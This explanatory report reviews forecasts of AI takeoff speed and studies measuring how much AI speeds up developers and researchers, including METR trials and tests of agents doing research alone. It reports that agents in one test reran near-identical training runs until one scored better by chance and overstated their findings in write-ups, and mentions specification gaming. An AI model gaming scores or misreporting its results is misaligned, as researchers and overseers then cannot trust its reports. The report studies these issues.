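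The study doesn't show how common each view is among AI researchers, because the 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample. They found some of them through workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI. Their definition of an intelligence explosion is also ambiguous about speed. They describe each generation of AI building the next "faster and better than the last time", but call the result exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. A participant who thought an explosion was possible might have had either steady or accelerating growth in mind.

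Earlier surveys led by the researcher Katja Grace asked AI experts about future milestones. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* reports that the experts gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion starting after AI can do "all tasks". This figure does not estimate how fast the explosion would be.

Answers to these surveys also depended heavily on wording. In 2023, experts gave very different forecasts when asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a certain probability. They also predicted that AI wouldn't manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably do so already.

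### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree after a year of rapid progress. In November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated r for computer chess, discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel, the podcaster who hosted the discussion, expects superintelligence by 2030 and defended that view the same month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

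These figures depend on both how fast takeoff is and when it starts. An explosion before 2029 requires AI to automate enough research in time, and progress to then accelerate quickly enough. Erdil's 20% could come from a 40% chance of the automation and a 50% chance of the acceleration if that happens, or from 25% and 80% respectively. The 80% estimate would reflect much more confidence in a fast takeoff.

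### Why a 90th percentile is not a ceiling

An expert whose 90th percentile for takeoff speed is 20 gives a 10% chance to speeds above 20, so a faster takeoff wouldn't contradict the expert, whereas a takeoff that exceeded a ceiling would prove an assumption behind that ceiling false. If the expert's probabilities are well calibrated, about one in ten true values will fall above the 90th percentile, but nobody can yet test that calibration for takeoffs.

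Experts can also give different 90th percentiles for the same quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch how long it would take to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The forecasters' 90th percentile was 2.1 calendar years, compared with about 6 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The forecasters' median was shorter for the time humans alone would need (11.5 years instead of 19) but longer for calendar time (one year instead of 0.3), so they must have expected AI to speed up research much less.

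Kokotajlo and Lifland's 10th percentile for the duration of this step, the fast end of their range, is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The step could not happen that quickly if it required even one three-month training run.

A percentile from a simulation may not match what the forecasters believe. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their 90th percentile for the last step, a million human-only years, is probably too high. Their simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, although their 90% interval for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier runs from 8 to 139 under one method. If the multiplier rose from 8 to 80 instead of from 25 to 250, the 19-year step would take about 11 months instead of 3.6.

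## How the choice of tasks makes a measured speed-up too low or too high

Measurements of how much AI already helps people could replace some of the guesses in these forecasts. But the measured speed-up for the same person using the same AI tools can vary with the tasks a study times. In *Formal Uplift*, a technical note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) compare three measures of speed-up and prove that, under certain assumptions, their order from smallest to largest is always the same.

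Uplift on old tasks starts from what a person did on a typical day before AI. It is the time those tasks took without AI, divided by the time they would take with it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value is the factor by which AI raises the worth of the person's work, allowing for the change in tasks. For a researcher, this is researcher uplift. Redwood Research describes a fourfold uplift of this kind as one that would leave a company indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who somehow worked four hours for every hour. The order is

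uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

### Why old tasks give a floor and new tasks a ceiling

METR illustrates the result with a software engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still splits the day equally, so daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

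The old list took eight hours without AI and would take six with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new list takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

The gain in value is at least 33%. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of everything on the old list in eight hours, which would be worth a third more. The engineer chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much.

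The upper bound comes from the choice the engineer made before AI. In eight hours, the engineer could have done two thirds of everything on the new list, but preferred four documents and four pull requests. The old output was therefore worth at least two thirds as much as the new output, so the new output is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

The gain is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

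The proof comes from the theory of price indices. In 1924, A. A. Konüs defined a true cost-of-living index as the ratio of what a household must spend at two sets of prices to reach the same standard of living. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) sets out the two inequalities that Konüs found. An index based on the household's old purchases is never lower than the true index, because it ignores the household's ability to switch to goods that have become relatively cheaper. An index based on the new purchases is never higher than the true index.

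In Cunningham and Whitfill's version, working time replaces money, so a task's price is the time it takes. Uplift measures how far prices have fallen. It is the inverse of a price index, so an upper bound on one gives a lower bound on the other. The engineer's old list of tasks now takes 6/8, or 0.75, of the time it did. That ratio is an upper bound on the price index, and its inverse, 1.33, is a lower bound on uplift.

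### When AI helps some tasks much more than others

If AI made every task five times as fast, all three measures would equal five. They differ only when AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and the gap can be very large. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Uplift on old tasks is +67%, uplift in value is +124% and uplift on new tasks is +200%.

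The table extends the example to other speed-ups, using the same formula for value. The engineer always spends half the day on each kind of work.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 8 times | +78% | +183% | +350% |
| 100 times | +98% | +900% | +4,950% |

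Uplift on old tasks can never reach +100% here, because the documents on the old list still take four hours. This is Amdahl's law again, but now it gives a lower bound on the speed-up, because it applies to an engineer who keeps the old proportions of documents and pull requests, and one who can change the mix may do better. Uplift on new tasks has no limit.

The row for an eightfold speed-up matches the simplest version of Kwa's calculation for Anthropic, and Kwa's figure of about 2.8 is the uplift in value. The bounds around it are about 1.8 and 4.5, so Kwa needs the economic model as well as the ordering to conclude that researcher uplift is above 2.

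When the two bounds are close together, Diewert recommends averaging the price indices by taking the square root of their product. In the table, this average exactly equals the uplift in value, but only because of the assumed formula for value and equal split of time. With bounds as far apart as +98% and +4,950%, the average depends almost entirely on such assumptions.

A study that reports only the share of time AI affects can also mislead, because the share may describe how people spent their time before or after they started using AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, an earlier draft by Cunningham (2026), calculates the gain in output when tasks that take up 10% of working time become five times as fast with AI.

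| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

At σ = 2, people move their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up. If those tasks took 10% of the day before AI, they take more now, and the gain is large. If they take 10% only after the move, they took about 2% before, and the gain is small. At σ = 0, people spend less time on the faster tasks, so the gain is larger if the 10% was measured after AI than if it was measured before.

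### Tasks done only because AI made them cheap

The gap between speed and value is widest for tasks that people would not do without AI. METR calls them "Cadillac tasks", after Cunningham's comparison with cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota. Someone who then buys a Cadillac instead of a Toyota gets a car that used to cost far more, but benefits only by the extra value they place on the Cadillac over the Toyota.

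In Cunningham's example, an economist spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. The economist now seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, so uplift on new tasks is about +99%. If the economist also spent five minutes a day on such reviews before AI, uplift on old tasks is only about 1%. With σ at 1, the value that keeps the time share constant, the gain in value is about 5%. The gain would be even smaller if the economist had hardly done any reviews before.

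Whitfill started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the Claude Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had already reduced the effort, but not enough to make the apps worth building. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that this history is evidence that the apps had low value, even though months of work had been cut to minutes.

Research code includes many such tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. These tasks still have some value. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and a person chooses to do it, work that would have taken an hour without AI must be worth at least one twenty-fifth of an hour of the person's other work. Kwa suggests that future models could use this reasoning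 to set a more cautious lower bound on researcher uplift.

Redwood Research also expected low-value code that is easy to produce to weaken the link between output and productivity. In one post, it guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. A commenter objected that good organisations check the quality of the code they merge. But code can work and pass careful review without being useful, so high standards don't remove the problem.

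Many measurements of AI's effect use new tasks. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts of whatever work people had given coding agents, and divided the estimated time without AI by the time with it. Letting participants choose their own tasks can also distort an experiment's results. In an update on its developer trials, METR (2026) reports that some participants had picked work that suited the agents.

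Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that these tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity statistics show only modest growth. This is plausible, but slow adoption would produce the same pattern, and they don't estimate how much of the gap each explains.

### The 17% productivity estimate

An estimate that starts from old tasks may still be prone to this kind of exaggeration. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known example. It covers the US economy and leaves out AI's effect on the pace of innovation, but its method could also be applied to AI research, where the same objections could be raised.

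Tamkin and McCrory took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each piece of work took, and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The average time saving was about 80%, a fivefold speed-up. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. If the whole economy adopted the AI models of the time over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

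METR restates the calculation for the whole period, in which people use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages. A fivefold speed-up on those tasks gives 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. Since the wage shares describe work before AI, the result looks like a lower bound on the gain in value.

But the 17% figure doesn't quite measure the speed-up on the old mix of tasks. Its formula comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation in economics, and for large changes it assumes that people do more of a task as it gets faster, so that the task's share of their time stays constant. If people kept to the old mix, a fivefold speed-up on 11% of the work would raise productivity by only about 10%. So 17% is a lower bound only if tasks substitute for each other at least as easily as the formula assumes.

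Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. With σ at 1 between the tasks in an occupation, the gain is 1.8 percentage points a year. It falls to 0.7–0.9 points when σ is 0.5 and rises to 2.2–2.6 when σ is 1.5. Allowing for Claude's failures, with σ kept at 1, lowers the gain to 1.0–1.2 points.

METR's main objection is that people also change what they do within each O*NET task. Suppose a manager spends ten hours a week on documents, all of them letters that AI can't speed up. Once AI can help write memos five times as fast, the manager spends nine hours on letters and one hour on memos that would have taken five hours without AI. The manager still spends ten hours on documents, and the conversations with Claude show a fivefold speed-up, so Tamkin and McCrory's method applies that speed-up to all ten hours. But the old work is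 no faster, and the uplift on new tasks is only 14/10, because the new mix of letters and memos would have taken 14 hours without AI. The value of the manager's documents has therefore risen by at most 40%, and perhaps by almost nothing.

METR therefore thinks 17% is probably too high. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, doubts this argument, saying that O*NET tasks are already narrow and that chatbots can do METR's two examples, translation and writing, from start to finish. But one O*NET task covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements, which leaves plenty of room for the kind of shift METR describes. METR doesn't measure this shift, so its size remains unclear.

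Other errors probably also make the estimate too high. Users tend to bring Claude the work it does best, and the conversations don't show the time users later spend checking and correcting the results. Anthropic notes that controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes a loss of time. With a saving of 40% instead of 80%, METR's version of the calculation would give about 6%.

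Anthropic says the estimate could become an approximate lower bound as models improve. This claim about future AI could be right even if 17% was too high for the models of 2025.

### When the order breaks down

The proof assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI helps with each. Suppose the engineer in METR's first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and switches to six documents and four pull requests a day. These tasks take eight hours with AI and would take ten without it, so uplift on new tasks is +25%. Uplift on old tasks is still +33%, but value, by the same formula as before, rises by only 22%. Uplift on old tasks, the supposed lower bound, is now higher than both the rise in value and the supposed upper bound, uplift on new tasks.

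Mistakes of this kind are realistic. Kwa points out that developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. People may also use AI because they enjoy it, because their employer wants them to, or because they expect practice to help later. Learning a new tool can be worthwhile even if it lowers output at first.

How work is divided into tasks is also partly arbitrary. In the manager's case, counting all documents as one task gives a fivefold speed-up on old work, but counting letters and memos as separate tasks gives no speed-up.

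Cunningham and Whitfill's proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. According to Windfall Trust, Ord criticised their assumptions about value, and they replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones. Konüs's inequalities partly support the reply. Without the doubling assumption, old tasks still give a lower bound on how much longer it would take to produce the old value without AI, and new tasks still give an upper bound for the new value. But these are different quantities, so the bounds no longer enclose a single number.

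An uplift measured on old tasks also does not set a lower bound on the gain in value. If producing a third more of everything increased total value by only a fifth, a 33% uplift on old tasks could raise value by less than 33%. AI research probably has such diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for compute. A lower bound on the time AI saves each researcher is therefore not a lower bound on how much AI speeds up research.

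## Controlled experiments with developers and AI agents

A randomised trial can measure how much time AI saves without anyone guessing how long the work would otherwise have taken. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI, then compare the times. METR has run two such trials with software developers, and other groups have tested how far AI agents get in research on their own.

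### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which covered AI tools from February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had an average of five years' experience with their project. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

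METR's participants listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one, so AI could not change what counted as a task. In studies that count lines of code instead, AI can seem to raise output just by making code longer. METR's participants wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but across 246 tasks of about two hours each, the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The raw times differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

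The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. METR considers this gap between belief and measurement better established than the slowdown, because the interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but is far from the forecasts.

METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines, and depended on unwritten knowledge that AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They were also too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help.

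These conditions made the trial a hard test for AI, and Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The interval of 2% to 39% doesn't account for such differences between settings. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to one setting and the tools of early 2025, and it doesn't limit how much AI could help developers now.

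### The late-2025 trial and the missing tasks

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the early-2025 trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Many developers had started using coding agents by then. The table converts the changes in time into speeds, where 1 means AI made no difference.

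| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed with AI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |

METR thinks the late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. The argument has four steps:

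1. Anyone who joins the trial has to do about half of their tasks without AI. Developers who expect the most from AI have the most to lose, and more of them refused to take part than in early 2025.
2. Those who join choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
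3. The coin flip comes after both of these choices. It makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but the tasks with the largest expected gains are already missing.
4. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI comes out too short.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight to a trial, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24%.

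Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the early-2025 trial and $50 in this one, so developers had less reason to accept working without AI. The change in pay also makes it harder to treat the returning developers' shift from a slowdown to a speed-up as a trend.

The argument works only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The early-2025 trial gives some reason to doubt this, since participants were wrong even about whether AI saved time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) checked this with data from the late-2025 trial. AI reduced the time taken by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by about 5% on the rest. This supports METR's argument only weakly, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the larger difference it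 gave.

TFD also made a rough correction for the missing work. Developers saved 6% of their time overall, and the developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and their gains were near the top of what the trial observed, the overall saving would be about 20%. This correction can't account for gains larger than any in the data, such as a 20-hour task that takes 2 hours with AI.

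Some of the trial's other problems make its time savings harder to interpret. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some reported that the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they used AI. Others had started to choose tasks that suited agents, so the time saved may exceed the gain in value.

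### Bias and chance

A result can be a lower bound because the experiment is biased towards low figures, or because chance is unlikely to have made the result too high by more than a certain amount. METR's argument is about bias, since missing tasks would make the estimate too low on average however many tasks the trial included. But a small trial can still come out too high by luck. Suppose AI really saves 5% on the submitted tasks and 12% on all of the developers' work. If the trial happens to measure a saving of 18%, its estimate is too high despite the bias.

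The slow end of the interval gives a statistical floor, which for both groups in the late-2025 trial is 9% more time with AI. If METR is right about the direction of the bias, this is also a cautious floor for the developers' work as a whole, because including the missing tasks would only raise the gain. But the floor is very weak. Both intervals include no effect, so the trial alone does not show that AI sped these developers up. METR's belief that it probably did relies partly on conversations with participants.

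The largest time savings in the intervals, 38% and 15%, aren't upper bounds on AI's effect either, because the true savings across all tasks, including the missing ones, could be larger. A larger trial would narrow the intervals, but only a different design could remove the bias.

### Giving everyone the same task

In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster in eight hours of active working time. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

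Nobody in the pilot could hold back a task or had to work without AI. But the figure of 1.8 is Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6, not over having no AI. If Opus 4.6 was no worse than having no AI on this task, Fable 5's gain over no AI was at least about 1.8. This lower bound doesn't allow for chance, and it applies only to a task where each change can be checked by timing it.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests estimating how long each task would take without AI and measuring only the time it takes with the latest AI. Fifty one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much with specialists in AI research. Nobody would have to work without AI, so refusals to do so would no longer matter. But the result would depend on guesses about how long the tasks take without AI, which a randomised trial doesn't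 need.

### AI agents doing research alone

Tests of agents without human help show which parts of research AI can already take over, but their results vary widely. In the most favourable test, agents competed with experienced researchers at reducing alignment failures, meaning unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

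For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. It also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The scoring added to this disadvantage, since a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of the three to five benchmarks. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' figure is also too high, because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

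In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test by Epoch AI, in which an agent had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

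Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated their findings in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't fully match it, so the models also had trouble carrying out the idea, not just coming up with it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, extra computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

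The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. They then abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

| Study | Task | Judge of success | Result |
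|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce a known failure in a small model | Automatic benchmarks, after about 30 minutes of training | Better than the best untested human idea on all seven failures compared |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | Benchmark scores at similar training times | 15% of a published method's gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, no gain for Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer a paper's research question | The paper's authors | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

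### Why clear measures of success help agents

When a computer can score each attempt quickly, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying many methods and keeping the best. In the Anthropic study, testing 150 methods at half an hour each took only about 75 hours on a single chip. Starting agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, presumably because the scores were enough to guide them. An agent answering an open question has no such score, so it has to decide what evidence would settle the question, and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or just that the test was too weak.

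Results for the same model also depend on the task. Fable 5, which failed Epoch AI's test, set a speed record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Similarly, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

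Measurability doesn't explain all the differences, because the agents did badly on Epoch AI's test even though it had a numerical score. Those agents were competing with a finished method that had already succeeded, while Anthropic's agents competed with untested proposals. Nobody has run the same agents against the same human competition on both kinds of task, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

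### What failures and successes can show

An agent may fail because of its instructions, the software around the model or a small budget, so a failed test can understate what AI can do. To reduce this problem, Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an extra day and repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Nearly all the same weaknesses appeared. The Opus agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, so more money would probably not have helped, but better software for planning and exploration might have.

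The choice of human baseline can also make agents look worse. Epoch AI compared its agents with a successful published method, but many human attempts to invent one fail and are never published. Without a group of people working under the same conditions, the 15% doesn't show how far the agents were from a typical researcher. Kirgis and colleagues used only two papers, and the graders, who had answers of their own to defend, knew that AI had written the submissions.

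Even if agents can't do research alone, a researcher could choose the direction and leave the engineering to them, which they did well in both of these papers. Their inability to work alone therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much they help people. It doesn't set one on takeoff speed either, because later models may overcome this weakness.

AI's success on a well-defined task can overstate how useful it is in real research, because people have already chosen the goal and built a reliable way to score it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even these newer models fell short of the standard for an employee.

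Checking the work also takes time. Owen and Bye had to examine every result because the agents' claims were unreliable. Where no benchmark exists, people may miss the agents' mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

How much these tests matter for takeoff depends on how much AI progress comes from improving measurable scores, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), expect agents to speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but don't expect this to cause explosive progress. They acknowledge being known for a particular position in this debate. If they are wrong, and developers can measure progress on most important problems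 with scores, Anthropic's result is a better guide to takeoff than the two rejected papers.

### Experiments on compute and labour

Even a perfect measurement of what agents can do would not show how much abundant AI labour could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, including the data used to estimate r, and should run experiments on three questions.

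Controlled experiments could measure how much software progress comes from better data. Past studies compared published models, which differ in both algorithms and data. Researchers could separate the two by training an old model design on new data and a new design on old data. If most gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might also produce better data.

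The proposal most relevant to compute bottlenecks is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they discover. At AI companies, compute and staff have grown together, so it is hard to tell their effects apart. Random budgets would break that link. An experiment could also vary labour while holding compute fixed, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, directly. The table shows what such an experiment would find, using the formula from the discussion of compute ceilings with equal weights on the two inputs.

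| σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

A tenfold increase in labour would be enough to tell whether σ is near zero, but it would hardly distinguish 0.83, which implies a ceiling of 32, from 1, which implies no ceiling. A thousandfold increase would clearly separate those two values. No one could hire enough people for that, but an experimenter could come closer with AI agents, as long as the extra copies did useful work instead of repeating each other's.

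Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, since easy transfer would make compute less of a bottleneck.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have given researchers or agents randomly chosen compute budgets to measure the effect on discoveries. METR's fixed-task pilot varied the AI model, and Epoch AI gave both of its agents the same 3,000 hours of computing. A simple first step would be to repeat Epoch AI's test with 300 and 30,000 hours.

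Researchers have made more progress on whether algorithms carry over to larger scales. The estimate Tadepalli cites used small training runs of older and newer model designs to separate gains that depend on scale from those that don't. Anthropic's agents found methods that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but those methods reduced bad behaviour rather than making training more efficient. Leading models are far larger than any of these. A full test would need as much compute as a leading training run, and Ho and Whitfill note that only a few organisations could supply that much.

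## Work records and self-reports from people using AI

Few developers will now give up AI for half of their tasks, so randomised trials have become expensive and hard to fill. Coding agents already record every session, and surveys are cheap. Researchers have therefore looked for uplift in work records, self-reported productivity, and AI companies' published output figures. None of this evidence includes a comparison group that worked without AI, so someone has to estimate how the work would have gone otherwise.

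### METR's transcript study

In February 2026, METR published an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had produced the month before. For each person, Deng divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

Deng measured the time with AI from the messages people typed. She counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted it once even if the person was directing several agents. She would count 20 minutes for someone who typed messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:25.

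To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, Deng used one language model to shorten the transcripts and another, GPT-5, to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. Deng instructed GPT-5 to count only successful work and to leave out abandoned requests, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced. If GPT-5 estimated that the engineer would have needed 100 minutes to produce the output of those 20 minutes, the time saving would be fivefold.

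Staff also made 34 estimates for comparison. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of theirs, which is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one.

Deng calls the result a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised each person's productivity, because most of the known errors make it too high:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. One person reviewed eight merged changes and judged that three and a half of them, with about 47% of the estimated hours, would not have happened without AI. If that work was worthless, a tenfold saving would shrink to about 5.3.
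- GPT-5 usually gave longer times than the staff did. It tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining, and it imagined a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in.
- The transcripts leave out the rest of the day. If someone codes with AI for four hours at a fourfold saving and spends four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the saving over the whole day is 2.5-fold.

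When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, all of their figures were below the ones Deng had calculated.

The bound is soft because some errors could make the estimated saving too small. A person might save even more time on work outside Claude Code, although Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven. The ten-minute windows also count a full ten minutes for a single short message, which makes the saving look too small, though they miss time spent reading an agent's work without typing, which makes it look too large.

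The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, and the other six ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng notes that METR's early-2025 trial had developers work on one task at a time, so it may have missed gains from working in parallel. But the tasks that people hand to a third or fourth agent may be the least valuable ones.

### Records of the engineers who build Codex

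Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three language models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged changes would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the median estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked on the code.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours of unassisted work | Days with at least 24 hours |
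|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's headline comparison is the rise from 2% to 8% over a year, but the 2% represents just two days. The rise from 1% at the end of 2025 is better evidence because the 1% is based on 578 days of work.

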